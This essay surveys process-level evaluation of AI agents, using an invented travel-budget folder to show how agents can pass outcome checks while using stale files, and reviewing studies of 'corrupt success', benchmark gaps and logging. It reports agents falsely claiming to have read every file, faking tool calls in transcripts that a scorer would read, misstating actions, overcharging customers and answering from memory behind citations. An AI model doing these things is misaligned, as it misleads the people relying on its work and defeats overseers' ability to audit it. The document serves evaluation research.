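# Process-level evaluation of AI agents: scoring which files and versions they use

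## Agents, file workspaces and the two things a test can score

Process-level evaluation grades what an AI agent did during a task as well as the result it produced. It is useful when careful and careless work can produce the same result, as can happen when an agent works from a folder of office files. For example, an agent can write a plausible summary from a draft that someone replaced last month, and the summary may not reveal the mistake.

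An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task over many steps by calling tools, such as opening, searching and writing files. The model itself only produces text. When that text requests a file, a surrounding program fetches the file, adds its contents to the model's next input and keeps a log. This program is the harness. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Work Agents*, a survey of agents that do digital knowledge work, count the model and the harness together as the agent. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from January 2026, applies the same view to testing: a score for "an agent" is a score for the model and the harness working together. This has practical consequences. If an agent never opens a spreadsheet, the model may have looked in the wrong place, or the search tool may skip spreadsheets, and the score alone will not separate the two. (A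 different program, which Anthropic calls the evaluation harness, hands out the tasks, records the runs and adds up the grades.)

The workspace is the set of folders and files the agent can reach during a task. Xu and colleagues also use the word to cover applications, business records, messages and other people, but most of the failures discussed here can happen with just a folder.

A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, including the agent's messages, its tool calls and what the tools returned. Some authors call it a transcript or a trace. A short one might consist of a folder listing, two file reads, one file write and a closing message. Because a model's output varies from run to run, the same agent may open the right file on one attempt and miss it on the next, and a trajectory is evidence about only one attempt. Anthropic therefore advises running each task several times.

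### A travel budget in five files

Take an invented case. The agent's instruction is to summarise the approved travel budget in a new document, summary.docx. The instruction does not say which file holds the approved budget, and the folder contains five candidates and companions:

| File | What it holds | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| budget_v2.xlsx | Sales 300,000; Research 180,000 | Draft |
| budget_v3.xlsx | Sales 280,000; Research 200,000 | Approved |
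| budget_final.xlsx | A total of 450,000 | Older draft, abandoned |
| approval.eml | An email that names v3 as the approved version | Proof of approval |
| travel_policy.docx | A rule that excludes contractor travel | In force, though contractor travel is zero this year |

A careful employee would read the email, take the figures from budget_v3.xlsx and check the policy for anything to leave out. The summary would then give Sales 280,000, Research 200,000 and a total of 480,000. File names are a poor guide to the right version, since the file marked "final" is an abandoned draft. The total is a poor guide too, because the draft in budget_v2.xlsx also adds up to 480,000.

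A required file is one that the evaluator has marked as needed to do the task properly. In the travel case, the required files are budget_v3.xlsx, approval.eml and travel_policy.docx. The email and the policy are also supporting documents, which are required files that supply rules, context or approval, even if the result quotes nothing from them. A stale version is one that a later or more authoritative version has replaced. For example, budget_v2.xlsx is stale because budget_v3.xlsx replaced it. Lineage means the relations between versions of a file, and between a file and the files derived from it. Evaluators sometimes draw these relations as a file dependency graph, with files as nodes and an arrow from each source file to the file that depends on it. The travel graph would have an arrow from each of the three required files to summary.docx.

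We consider two failures. The agent may copy its figures from a stale version, budget_v2.xlsx, or it may ignore a supporting document. Suppose it picks budget_v3.xlsx because 3 is the highest number, and opens neither the email nor the policy. Its summary will be entirely correct, but only because it guessed the right version and the policy happened to exclude nothing. In a year with contractor travel, failing to open the policy could put a wrong figure in the summary.

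Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) grade intermediate decisions in *Workspace-Bench 1.0*, a benchmark of office tasks in large simulated workspaces, and they give both failures as their reason. Their example is an agent whose summary reads well although it used an outdated version of a file or did not take account of a document it needed. They conclude that a single success rate is not enough to diagnose what an agent does in a workspace. Their folders contain the usual revisions, such as report_v1, report_reviewed and report_final. Their argument supports the benchmark's design but does not show how often agents fail in these ways.

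### The answer, the file, the final state and the steps

A test of the travel-budget agent could check any of four things. The first is the answer, which here is the closing message that reports a total of 480,000. The second is the delivered file, including whether summary.docx opens and has the right figures for both departments. The third is the final state of the system, meaning everything the run left behind, including whether summary.docx is in the right folder and the five original files are intact. The fourth is the steps in the trajectory, which show which files the agent opened and when.

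An agent's final answer can look fine even when the state it leaves behind is wrong. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends by saying it has booked the flight, and a test of the state checks whether the reservation exists in the database.

Xu and colleagues divide agent benchmarks in much the same way, into four levels: answer, artifact (a deliverable such as a document or a piece of code), environment state and workflow. Their answer-level example is CRMArena, which has agents query a company's customer records but scores only the submitted answer. Xu and colleagues point out that a correct answer does not establish that the queries behind it were correct. At the artifact level, OmegaUse-OfficeVal requires office files to be valid, openable and editable before it scores their content, and it deducts marks for unintended damage. At the environment-state level, Terminal-Bench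 2.0 tests the final state of a sealed software environment and disregards the commands that led there. Checking the final state allows any route to the goal, so an agent is not penalized for working in an unexpected order. However, this method is poorly suited to evaluating file use, because reading a file does not normally change its contents, and a policy document that the agent studied looks the same afterwards as one it never opened.

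The survey's workflow level covers a whole multi-step delivery, including the final result, the intermediate requirements and the dependencies among objects as well as the steps. For the travel budget, it is better to score the steps separately from the delivery, because the interesting runs are those where wrong steps still produce a correct delivery.

An outcome score is a score based only on the final answer, the delivered files or the final state of the system. A process score is based on what the agent did on the way, such as which files and versions it used. The difference is easy to see in the notation of Xu and colleagues, who write an assessment, slightly simplified, as

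S = V(T, E₀, τ, E, O)

where T is the task, E₀ the workspace at the start, τ the trajectory, E the workspace at the end and O the outcome produced. An outcome score is one that leaves out τ. It follows that if two runs begin with the same task and folder and end with the same outcome and the same workspace, an outcome score has no basis for telling them apart. A better grader would not help, because the difference is absent from what the grader reads.

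*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer service desk whose written procedure requires an eligibility check before any refund. The software issues the refund whether or not the check took place, as a real payments system would, and if the amount is correct, the customer gets the same reply either way. Similarly, a folder doesn't prevent an agent from copying from an abandoned draft.

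### Criteria, rubrics and judges

To grade any of this, an evaluator has to state requirements. A criterion is one requirement that a grader marks as met or unmet, or scores on a short scale. It can be about the delivered file, such as "The summary gives Research as 200,000", or about the steps, such as "The agent opened approval.eml before it wrote the summary". A rubric is the full list of criteria for a task and may mix both kinds.

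Papers use the word "rubric" in different ways, which can mislead readers. Tang and colleagues call each criterion a "rubric", and so does *WebArena-Pro* (2026), a benchmark of tasks for web agents. The 7,399 rubrics in Workspace-Bench are therefore individual requirements, spread over 388 tasks.

The grader may be a program, a person or another model. Anthropic describes programs as fast, cheap and repeatable, but liable to reject valid solutions that don't match the expected pattern. Human experts set the standard but are slow and expensive. A judge is a language model, sometimes with its own tools, that grades another model's run. Judges can grade open-ended work, but their verdicts can vary between runs and need calibration against human graders. Xu and colleagues distinguish judges that only read the material they receive from judges that collect evidence themselves by opening files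 and inspecting traces. The second kind can find evidence scattered across many files, but may miss checks or judge inconsistently.

For the travel budget, a short program could check whether the trajectory contains a successful call to open approval.eml. A judge model or a person would have to decide whether the wording of the summary respects the travel policy. The choice of grader does not determine the kind of score. For example, a judge model that receives only summary.docx and the closing message gives an outcome score, however capable it is.

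### History: from steps in mathematics to partial credit

Researchers compared outcome and process feedback on mathematics before anyone applied the distinction to file use. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained models on school mathematics with feedback on either the final answer or the steps leading to it. They measured wrong answers and also "trace error", the share of correctly answered problems whose working contained at least one wrong step. Both kinds of feedback led to similar rates of wrong answers, but a low trace error required feedback on steps, or a learned scoring model that imitated such feedback. Trace error fell from 14.0% in the best earlier work to 3.4%. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, moved to harder problems and collected 800,000 human labels on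 individual steps. Their step-trained scoring model, choosing among many candidate solutions, found a correct one for 78% of the test problems and did better than a model trained on final answers. They also observed that automatic checks of final answers misgrade solutions that reach the correct answer by incorrect reasoning. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, brought partial credit to agents, objecting that a success rate counts a nearly finished run and a barely started one as the same failure. They introduced a progress rate, which for many tasks is the largest share of hand-labelled subgoals the agent has reached. For the task of putting a clean egg in a microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, set office tasks in a simulated software firm and awarded points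 at checkpoints. The best agent they report completed 30.3% of the tasks and scored 39.3% with partial credit.

Partial credit is easily mistaken for a process score. The progress rate in AgentBoard compares the state the agent has reached with the state it should reach, so it measures how far the agent got and is silent on which sources it used. Checkpoints in TheAgentCompany can go either way: some of the checking programs inspect the workspace, and others read the browsing history or the sequence of actions. The benchmark's partial score is

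0.5 × (points earned ÷ points available) + 0.5 × F

where F is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. Suppose the travel task had four checkpoints of one point each: summary.docx exists, it is in the right folder, it names both departments, and it gives a total of 480,000. An agent that forgot one department would score 0.5 × 0.75, or 0.375. An agent that took everything from the stale budget_v2.xlsx would score a perfect 1. The scale is finer than pass or fail, but it is finer about completeness only.

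Partial credit is still in use. *WebArena-Pro* reports the share of criteria passed alongside its success rate, and counts a criterion as failed if any of its prerequisites failed.

The mathematical precedent also doesn't carry over neatly to agents. A line of algebra can usually be judged right or wrong on its own. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) observes that the correctness of a single agent action is not clear-cut, and that models that score steps have to estimate it from how the run turns out. For example, an agent can open budget_v2.xlsx to compare drafts without making an error, even if relying on that file would be one. File use does, however, have an advantage as evidence. The steps in the mathematical work were the model's written reasoning, which need not reflect how the model reached its answer. *GroundEval* (2026), a method for scoring agents without a judge,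 avoids that problem by evaluating only externally observable traces, and a call that opens a file is one such trace.

Interest in the steps now extends beyond research on training. In its work on agents that cheat on benchmarks, the US standards agency NIST (2025) notes that evaluators increasingly want to know how an agent solved a task as well as whether it did. *Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) raises a reasonable objection to this extra grading. It grants that feedback on steps helps in training models and in selecting among their outputs, but sets a harder condition for evaluation, where a process score should still predict some consequence the team cares about once the team knows the outcome and the cost. For the travel budget, which spreadsheet the agent read makes little difference if nobody will ever use anything but this year's total. But if the same agent will prepare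 next year's summary, when contractors may be travelling, it would be good to know now whether it opens the policy.

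## How a correct-looking result can hide a wrong source

An agent can use the wrong file and still pass an outcome check in roughly four ways. The right and wrong versions may agree on every value the evaluator checks. The agent may ignore a document that would not have changed the result in that case. The check may cover only part of the result. Or the agent may make a mistake, then notice and correct it before it finishes.

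### Passing with the wrong file

The draft and the approved travel budget both total 480,000, so a program has to check the department figures to tell them apart. With a longer budget, though, an evaluator may check only a few values, and a small sample can easily miss the ones that changed. Suppose the budget has ten lines, two of them differ between the versions, and the checker tests three lines chosen at random. There are 120 ways to choose three lines from ten, and 56 ways to choose three from the eight lines that agree. The checker therefore misses both changed lines with probability

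C(8,3) / C(10,3) = 56 / 120 ≈ 47%

An agent that copied the entire budget from the stale version would pass almost half the time. Testing five of the ten lines lowers its chance of passing to 22%, and the evaluator has to test eight to get it below 5%. An evaluator who knows which lines changed can test just one of those.

When contractor travel is zero, summary.docx is the same whether or not the agent opened the travel policy, so checking more values won't reveal that the agent ignored it. The evaluator can either look at the agent's steps or add some contractor travel to the folder, so that ignoring the policy produces a wrong number. Adding travel may well be easier, but it only works when building a test, because someone reviewing logs of real work can't change the folder the agent used.

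In *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, Hua, Na and colleagues (2026) argue that a score is no evidence about the parts of a work product that nobody checked. One of their examples is a task from APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, which requires a script that uploads a file of user records, users.csv, to a storage service. Six tests check that the script runs and leaves a correctly formatted, non-empty file in the right place. Hua and colleagues ran three faulty scripts against those tests. One uploaded five dummy users taken from a different document, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three scripts passed all six tests, but failed an extra test that compared the uploaded rows with users.csv.

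They then read the test code for all 25 public tasks of this type. In 13 of them, a script could alter content that should have come from the source data and still pass every test. They confirmed this by running altered scripts in two of the tasks. In one, the script passed all 14 tests even though it never queried the ticketing system it was supposed to archive and uploaded a table with headings but no rows. Most of the gaps were in outputs with many records, where checking one value does little to verify the others. The audit does not show that any agent has exploited these gaps.

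Hua and colleagues found that a model can get credit on OfficeQA Pro without using the right source. The benchmark consists of numerical questions about a large collection of US Treasury bulletins, and the grader compares only the final number with the reference answer. A model that memorized the figure in training gets the same credit as one that found it in the right bulletin, although the benchmark's stated purpose is to test reasoning grounded in the documents. Hua and colleagues suggest also asking for the cited tables and extracted values.

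The last way a correct result can hide a wrong source is that the agent recovers from the error. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents instructions that pointed to an obsolete location, and the agents worked around the error and fixed the bug in nearly every run. *AgentLens* (2026) calls correct patches that come from a poor process "Lucky Passes".

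### Equal pass rates, different agents

The damage to a benchmark score is easy to work out. Let q be the share of runs in which an agent uses a stale version, a its pass rate when it uses the right version, and c its pass rate when it uses the stale one. Then

pass rate = (1 − q)a + qc

Agent A never uses a stale version, so q = 0, and it passes 80% of its runs. Agent B uses a stale version in 40% of its runs. It passes 86.7% of runs with the right version and still passes 70% with the stale one, because the two versions are similar. Its overall pass rate is 0.6 × 0.867 + 0.4 × 0.7, which is also 80%.

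The two agents are tied on the leaderboard. Suppose the versions then diverge so much that no result built on the stale one can pass, so c = 0. Agent A still scores 80%, but Agent B falls to 0.6 × 0.867, or 52%. The 28 points it lost are the term qc, which made up 35% of its original passes.

An evaluator who sees only the 80% cannot predict any of this, since many combinations of q, a and c produce the same number. Recording which version each run used gives q, and sorting the runs by version gives a and c. The prediction assumes that Agent B keeps choosing stale files as often as before. An agent might look harder once two versions obviously disagree, in which case 52% is too pessimistic. Agent B also does better than Agent A whenever it has the right file, so a team that knew where B's failures came from might prefer to keep B and fix its file selection.

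*Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with a small study, makes the general argument for reporting both kinds of number. It lists shortcuts observed in research agents, such as taking an answer from an image's caption without analysing the image, reading a paper's abstract instead of the paper, and finding the answer on the wrong website. Some agents recalled facts from training when they should have looked them up. The paper proposes a checklist of yes-or-no questions about the steps a task requires. A judge model answers the questions, and the compliance score is the share of yes answers. Evaluators can give extra weight to risky omissions.

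The evaluation covered three agents, using 15 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of research questions, and five new tasks that could not have leaked onto the internet. On the GAIA tasks, the agent built on o3-mini got 40% of the answers right and the one built on GPT-4.1-mini got 33%, but GPT-4.1-mini had the higher weighted compliance score, 70 to 44. With 15 tasks, the gap in accuracy is a single answer, which is too small to show that o3-mini was the better researcher. The gap in compliance is much larger, and it reappeared on the new tasks, where GPT-4.1-mini scored 80 and o3-mini scored 40.

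One of the new questions asked for the total points that drivers over 28 had scored in a particular Formula 1 race. The GPT-4.1 agent answered correctly with a compliance score of 84. It lost marks for adding up the points itself when the checklist required a code tool. The GPT-4.1-mini agent scored 97 but answered incorrectly. So an agent can follow the procedure closely and still get the wrong answer, and some deviations that lose marks are nearly harmless.

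### "Corrupt success" in customer service

The largest claims about hidden process failures come from tests of customer-service agents. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, March 2026) introduces a method called Procedure-Aware Evaluation and applies it to τ-bench, a benchmark where the agent plays a customer-service representative for an airline or an online shop and a second language model plays the customer. The agent has a written policy and tools that read and change a database. The main test is whether the database ends up in the right state. Cao and colleagues ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 four times on each task and had GPT-5 judge the complete transcripts.

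Each of the four consistency checks compares two parts of the record. For example, a customer might want to move a $200 flight to another day under a policy that normally charges $50 for changes.

- Data faithfulness compares what the agent tells the customer with what the tools returned. An agent that quotes the original fare as $150 fails.
- Policy faithfulness compares the agent's statements about the rules with the written policy. Inventing a fee of $30 is a failure.
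- Policy compliance compares the agent's actions with the policy. The agent fails if it makes the change before the customer has agreed.
- Execution consistency compares what the agent claims to have done with its actual tool calls, and catches an agent that announces a change it never made.

Two further checks test whether the agent respected the customer's stated wishes and answered their questions. Each of the six checks gives a 1 or 0, and Cao and colleagues multiply all six by the benchmark's own result, so one violation turns a success into a failure. They call a run that passes the benchmark but fails any of the six checks a "corrupt success". The last column below is the share of each model's successes that were corrupt.

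| Domain and model | Success rate | Success rate with all six checks | Corrupt share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retail, GPT-5 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 27% |
| Retail, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.61 | 0.27 | 56% |
| Retail, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 76% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 27% |
| Airline, Kimi-K2-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.30 | 38% |
| Airline, Mistral-Large-3 | 0.40 | 0.09 | 78% |

This is the source of the headline figure that 27–78% of reported successes hid violations. Reliability fell even more. GPT-5 passed all four attempts on 58% of the retail tasks by the benchmark's standard, but on 24% when all six checks applied. The only change in ranking was in retail, where Mistral beat Kimi on the benchmark's score but lost to it on the stricter one. GPT-5 stayed first in both the retail and airline domains.

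Among the violations in the transcripts, the closest to a wrong-file error is a Kimi run in which a customer asked to cancel a flight from Philadelphia to LaGuardia. The agent found five reservations and opened three, but never opened the right one. It settled on a trip from Newark to Orlando, then transferred the customer to a human colleague with a note describing that reservation as the Philadelphia one. The run got full marks because the correct outcome in the benchmark was to cancel nothing, which is what the agent did.

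In a GPT-5 run, a customer falsely claimed to be a Gold member. The agent looked up the customer's profile, which listed a regular membership, but still wrote "Gold member" in its note to the human colleague. In a Mistral run, the agent quoted $69 for an upgrade, got the customer's consent, and then charged $209. The final database matched the benchmark's expected state.

That last result is hard to call correct, since the customer paid three times the agreed price. The check missed the overcharge because it didn't compare the charge with the quote. Some corrupt successes are therefore bad outcomes that the benchmark didn't measure, and a broader outcome check could catch them. The 27–78% figure includes both these and runs where only the process was wrong.

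The four consistency checks also don't test whether the agent chose the right source. An agent that reads budget_v2.xlsx and reports its figures accurately passes data faithfulness, even if that is the wrong version. It fails policy compliance only if a written rule requires the approved version. The study is good evidence that outcome checks miss process failures, but its figures don't estimate how often agents use stale files.

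### Does the finding hold up?

GPT-5 was both the judge and one of the agents evaluated, and it ranked first, which raises concern about bias. *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026) compared four judges on complaint handling and found that each favoured agents from its own model family. GPT-5 showed the weakest preference, which is somewhat reassuring. However, the paper measured general ratings, and a judge could be fair in those ratings and still miss rule violations by agents from its own family.

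Cao and colleagues checked all 131 corrupt successes in the airline domain by hand and confirmed 124: 30 of 32 for GPT-5, 34 of 36 for Kimi and 60 of 63 for Mistral. Excluding the seven false alarms changes the corrupt share of airline successes only slightly, to about 25% for GPT-5, 35% for Kimi and 75% for Mistral. In a separate random sample of 150 of the judge's findings, 134 were confirmed.

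This review could find false alarms but not missed violations, because the reviewers read only runs that the judge had flagged. If GPT-5 was lenient when judging its own runs, the evidence would be in the GPT-5 runs that nobody reread. The true shares could be higher than reported, and GPT-5's lead is less secure than its confirmation rate suggests.

The full review also left out retail, where the ranking changed. That reversal probably still holds. To undo it, about a fifth of Mistral's flagged retail successes would have to be false alarms and none of Kimi's, and there is no sign of such a large difference in error rates in either the sample or the airline review.

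The comparison of error types is weaker. In one GPT-5 run, the simulated customer confirmed a booking and ended the conversation in the same message, so the agent had no turn left to make the booking. Cao and colleagues rightly blame the simulator. Two of the Mistral runs they describe ended the same way, one before the agent could change a reservation and the other before it could cancel one. But in those runs they count the missing action against the model and suggest a systematic weakness in carrying out actions. Both runs still count as corrupt because they contained other violations.

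That GPT-5 run also exposed a fault in the benchmark. The airline's policy allowed a new booking, but the task counted any database change as a failure. If the simulator had let the agent finish, the agent would have scored zero for serving the customer correctly. Other auditors have found many faults in the original airline tasks. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies, and Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* page, part of a public leaderboard for agents, lists known faults in 24 of the 50 tasks. Sierra, the company behind τ-bench, has since released many corrections. Contradictory policies make it harder to say what counts as a violation, so they affect the process score as well as the outcome score.

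Another reason the corrupt shares are so high is that the airline tasks credit a lot of bad work. Many of them test whether the agent will refuse a request, and a refusal leaves the database unchanged, so an agent can pass by doing nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calculates that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks. Mistral's success rate on the airline tasks was 40%, though the comparison is rough because the tasks have been revised several times.

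*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, November 2026) provides better evidence because it tests newer models and grades them with a program rather than a language model. Its 47 simulated cases are based on the work of patient advocates, who help patients obtain care that a clinician has recommended. At every action, the program checks whether the agent has the necessary permission, whether the action is prohibited, and whether the facts the agent relies on come from a source it has already confirmed. Fourteen models each completed three runs of every case. Of the 921 runs that reached every required outcome, 254 (28%) broke at least one rule, and 126 of those contained an action or message without proper evidence.

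Claude Opus 5 reached the required outcomes in 81.6% of its runs, and in 52.5% of its runs it did so without breaking a rule. Kimi K3 ranked fourth on outcomes and tied for seventh once the rules counted, though with only 47 cases the order among the leading models is uncertain. A language model translates the agents' requests into operations that the program can check, and its mistakes could affect some results. Even so, 28% is close to the bottom of the range that Cao and colleagues reported. The top of that range may reflect Mistral-Large-3 and an easily satisfied benchmark more than agents in general.

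### Does the route matter if the result is right?

One can reasonably argue against scoring which files an agent uses. People want a correct summary, and most don't care which files the agent opened to produce it. Under rules about steps, an agent can lose points for taking a sensible route that the evaluator didn't think of, and checking the steps costs money.

Process violations can also be petty. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes an airline run that earned a perfect outcome score and 85 out of 100 from the paper's process grader. The agent had correctly cancelled two duplicate bookings, but its violations included remarking that the customer's itinerary "now makes more sense", which broke a rule against subjective comments. If violations like that count, almost any agent can be made to look unreliable. Cao and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with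 their gate, which disqualifies a run for a slight misstatement of policy just as it does for an unauthorized charge.

So the route needs a justification beyond tidiness, and for most office work I think the best one is that agents are used repeatedly. An agent may get a single summary right by luck, but the habit that produced it will still be there next month. Vasudevan and colleagues found that lapses do recur. When a model had a permission failure on a case, it had one in at least two of its three runs on that case 68% of the time. They also found that rule-breaking runs were longer on average than clean ones, which counts against the idea that agents break rules to find an efficient shortcut. This evidence doesn't show that agents with a bad process and good results later produce worse results than agents with a good process, so the earlier demand that a process score predict something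 beyond the outcome is still fair.

An agent that habitually picks the highest version number will make a visible error as soon as someone saves an unapproved budget_v4.xlsx. Gritta and colleagues argue more generally that answers are less stable than the process for finding them. The correct budget total changes every year, but the agent always has to find the approved version.

Auditability matters even if nothing ever changes. Hua and colleagues point out that a reviewer cannot verify a figure without its source, even if the figure is accurate. Suppose a finance director asks why the summary gives Research 200,000. An agent that read approval.eml can point to the approval, but one that guessed has no source to give, so somebody has to redo the search before signing and the guess has saved no work.

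The argument is strongest for irreversible actions. Vasudevan and colleagues give the examples of submitting an appeal and releasing a patient's records to the wrong party. If an agent sends a patient's medical details to a clinic without consent, the patient is harmed by losing some privacy, even if they eventually get the right wheelchair.

If none of these considerations applies, there is no need to score the agent's route. If two files are identical copies, it doesn't matter which one the agent read. The order in which it opened three documents rarely matters either, and neither does opening a stale draft that it didn't use. The GPT-4.1 agent that added up a few Formula 1 scores without a code tool is no cause for concern, since anyone can check the sum in seconds. The same goes for a one-off travel summary if a person has already done the checking the agent skipped, by comparing every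 figure with the approved budget and applying the policy. Marking the agent down for not opening approval.eml would not improve that summary.

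## What a run's records can prove about file use

Before marking an agent down for ignoring approval.eml, an evaluator has to establish that the agent ignored it. Evaluators usually work from whatever records the run left behind, and those records differ a good deal in what they can prove. For example, a log may contain a call to open the email even though the model received an error message instead of the text.

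### Five kinds of record

Evaluators usually start with the harness's tool-call log. For an ordinary file-reading tool, a log of both calls and results is strong evidence, because it shows that the agent requested budget_v3.xlsx and what text it received. A log of calls alone is much weaker evidence, since a call can fail or a tool can cut a long file short. When a command starts another program, the log contains the command but may not show which files that program opened.

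The operating system can keep its own log of the files used during a run. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that records successful file reads, writes and renames on Linux, whichever program performs them. The monitor added 0.2–3.5% to running time in the paper's tests. An outside service, such as a mail server, can similarly log the requests it receives. But these logs contain nothing about the model. A search tool that indexes a folder opens every file in it, so the operating system's log would show a read of approval.eml even if the model never saw its contents. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by labelling system events with the model interaction that led to them, at an average overhead below 8%.

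Snapshots of the workspace before and after the run show which files the agent created, changed or deleted. Like any check of the final state, they show almost nothing about which files the agent read, and they miss temporary files and changes. If an agent copies budget_v2.xlsx, takes figures from the copy and then deletes the copy, neither snapshot will contain it. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) found that neither the final workspace nor the agents' final reports reliably showed what happened during a run, while independent file-system logs did.

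A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's bytes. Identical files have the same hash, and in practice any change to a file produces a different one. If the harness stores a hash each time the agent reads a file, an evaluator can later prove that the agent read exactly the approved spreadsheet, even if somebody has since renamed or overwritten it. But saving a spreadsheet again can change its hash without changing any figures, because the program may update hidden details such as the time of saving. The evaluator also still needs to know which version was approved, because a hash doesn't record that.

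The last record is the agent's own account. *ContextBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, has them submit their work with a list of the files and line ranges they examined. Such a list is easy to collect, but it proves only what the agent claimed to have examined.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, tested how far to trust agents' claims about what they have read. They gave twelve models five review tasks, each with between 100 and 519 files to read, and compared the agents' reports with their logs. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread. It falsely claimed a complete review in 409 of those runs and failed to mention the gap in another 213, so 80% of the incomplete reviews were misleading. These rates do not describe ordinary office work, because the researchers made the tasks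 demanding after simpler collections failed to produce the behaviour reliably. But they are high enough that a claim such as "I checked the travel policy" should count for very little without a log to support it.

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 71 works, sorts links between records by origin. Software records instrumented links as they happen, a person or model works out inferred links later, and the agent asserts declared links, which are the weakest. A model's written reasoning about why it chose a file is also declared evidence, even though it is in the same log as the tool calls.

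Even an instrumented log is unreliable if someone untrustworthy can edit it. Wang and colleagues found no report of tamper-evident logs among the observability and provenance systems they reviewed. Smyth and colleagues recount an incident, investigated by the evaluation organisation METR, in which agents that expected a scorer to read their transcripts tried ways of tampering with those transcripts. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear signs of faked tool calls. An evaluator should therefore store the log somewhere the agent can't write to.

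### A ladder of evidence

"The agent used the file" can mean several things, some much harder to prove than others. The claims below are about the approved travel budget, ordered from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence in the travel case | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The agent saw the file's name | A folder listing includes budget_v3.xlsx | The agent never opened it |
| The agent opened the file | A call to open budget_v3.xlsx succeeded | The tool returned only a cover sheet |
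| The file's contents reached the model | A tool result includes "Research 200,000" | The agent took its figures from the draft, which it also read |
| The result contains the file's contents | summary.docx gives Research as 200,000 | The agent got the figure somewhere else, such as an old email |
| The result changes when the file changes | With Research changed to 210,000 in budget_v3.xlsx, a new run reports 210,000 | The change may be a chance difference between runs |

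Many logs don't clearly distinguish between opening a file and getting its contents to the model. To separate the two, Smyth and colleagues collect the lines in each file that appear in no other file in the workspace, ignoring case, punctuation and spacing. A file counts as "touched" only if at least one of those lines appears in text that a tool returned to the model. A file name, a path or a command is not enough. In the travel folder, a tool result containing the total of 480,000 would not show which version the model received, since both v2 and v3 have that total, but "Research 200,000" could only have come from v3. If approval.eml also quoted that line, the line could no longer be used as evidence.

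Their results suggest that it is worth checking whether the relevant text reached the model. They planted defects in the files and recorded in advance which lines an agent would need in order to notice each one. The agents reported the defect 83.2% of the time when all the necessary lines had reached the model, and 1.8% of the time otherwise. So an agent that received the relevant text probably used it, and one that never received it almost certainly didn't.

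Sometimes a model receives a text but reports what one would expect it to say. When Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single faulty mathematical proof to check, in some runs the model approved it and restated the bad step in its correct form. Similarly, an agent could open v3 of a budget and then report the figure it remembers from v2.

Finding a file's contents in the result is often better evidence that the agent used the file, but a claim can match a source without coming from it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, replaced facts in the passages they gave to models with false values and asked the same questions again. Depending on the model, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could classify kept the original value, meaning the model had answered from memory. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of these claims. A standard automatic check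 of whether the passages supported each claim did no better than chance at identifying the claims made from memory. These were small open models answering questions, so the percentages don't carry over to office agents. An agent is also unlikely to have memorized a private travel budget, but it could easily have read the same figure in another file.

Training agents to give correct answers doesn't seem to make their citations more faithful. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) compared three search agents trained this way with the models they started from. Citation faithfulness didn't detectably change in eleven of twelve comparisons, and it got slightly worse in the twelfth. *LEDGER* (2026) draws a graph connecting an agent's final claims to the tool calls and files behind them, which makes the evidence easier to review. But a link from a file to a claim it supports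 doesn't show that the claim would have been different without the file.

The absence of a trace in the result proves even less about whether the agent read a file. In a case from *PrivacyPeek* (2026), an agent that was supposed to send a project update opened an unrelated file of server passwords. It left the details out of its main answer, but repeated the administrator password word for word when the testers asked a follow-up question. Supporting documents can also go unmentioned harmlessly. The travel policy, for example, doesn't affect the summary in a year without contractor travel, even if the agent read it.

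An evaluator shouldn't demand the same level of proof for every file. A figure in the summary should match the approved spreadsheet, and its source line should have reached the model. For the policy, an ordinary run's records can show at most that the relevant rule reached the model. The highest level, proof that the outcome depended on a file, always requires another run with that file changed. As Wang and colleagues point out about dependence in general, a log can show that an agent used something but not that the outcome depended on it.

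### Scripts, fragments, copies and old extracts

Agents often read files by writing a short script. Suppose the travel agent runs a script that opens every spreadsheet in the folder and prints a total for each. The operating system's log shows that the script opened all three budgets, but the model received only the totals, which were 480,000, 480,000 and 450,000, so it would be a mistake to credit the agent with reading the approved department figures.

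A script can also break the order of the ladder by copying stale department figures from budget_v2.xlsx straight into summary.docx, so that they end up in the result without ever reaching the model. An evaluator who checked only the text that tools returned would conclude that the agent hadn't touched the draft. The operating system's log would show one program reading the draft and writing the summary. That is good reason to look further, but it isn't conclusive, because the program may have read several files and copied from only one. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their monitor deliberately records more links than there were real transfers of data. It also misses files that a program maps directly into memory. When a script does the copying, the best evidence is usually the script's own code, so the harness should save it.

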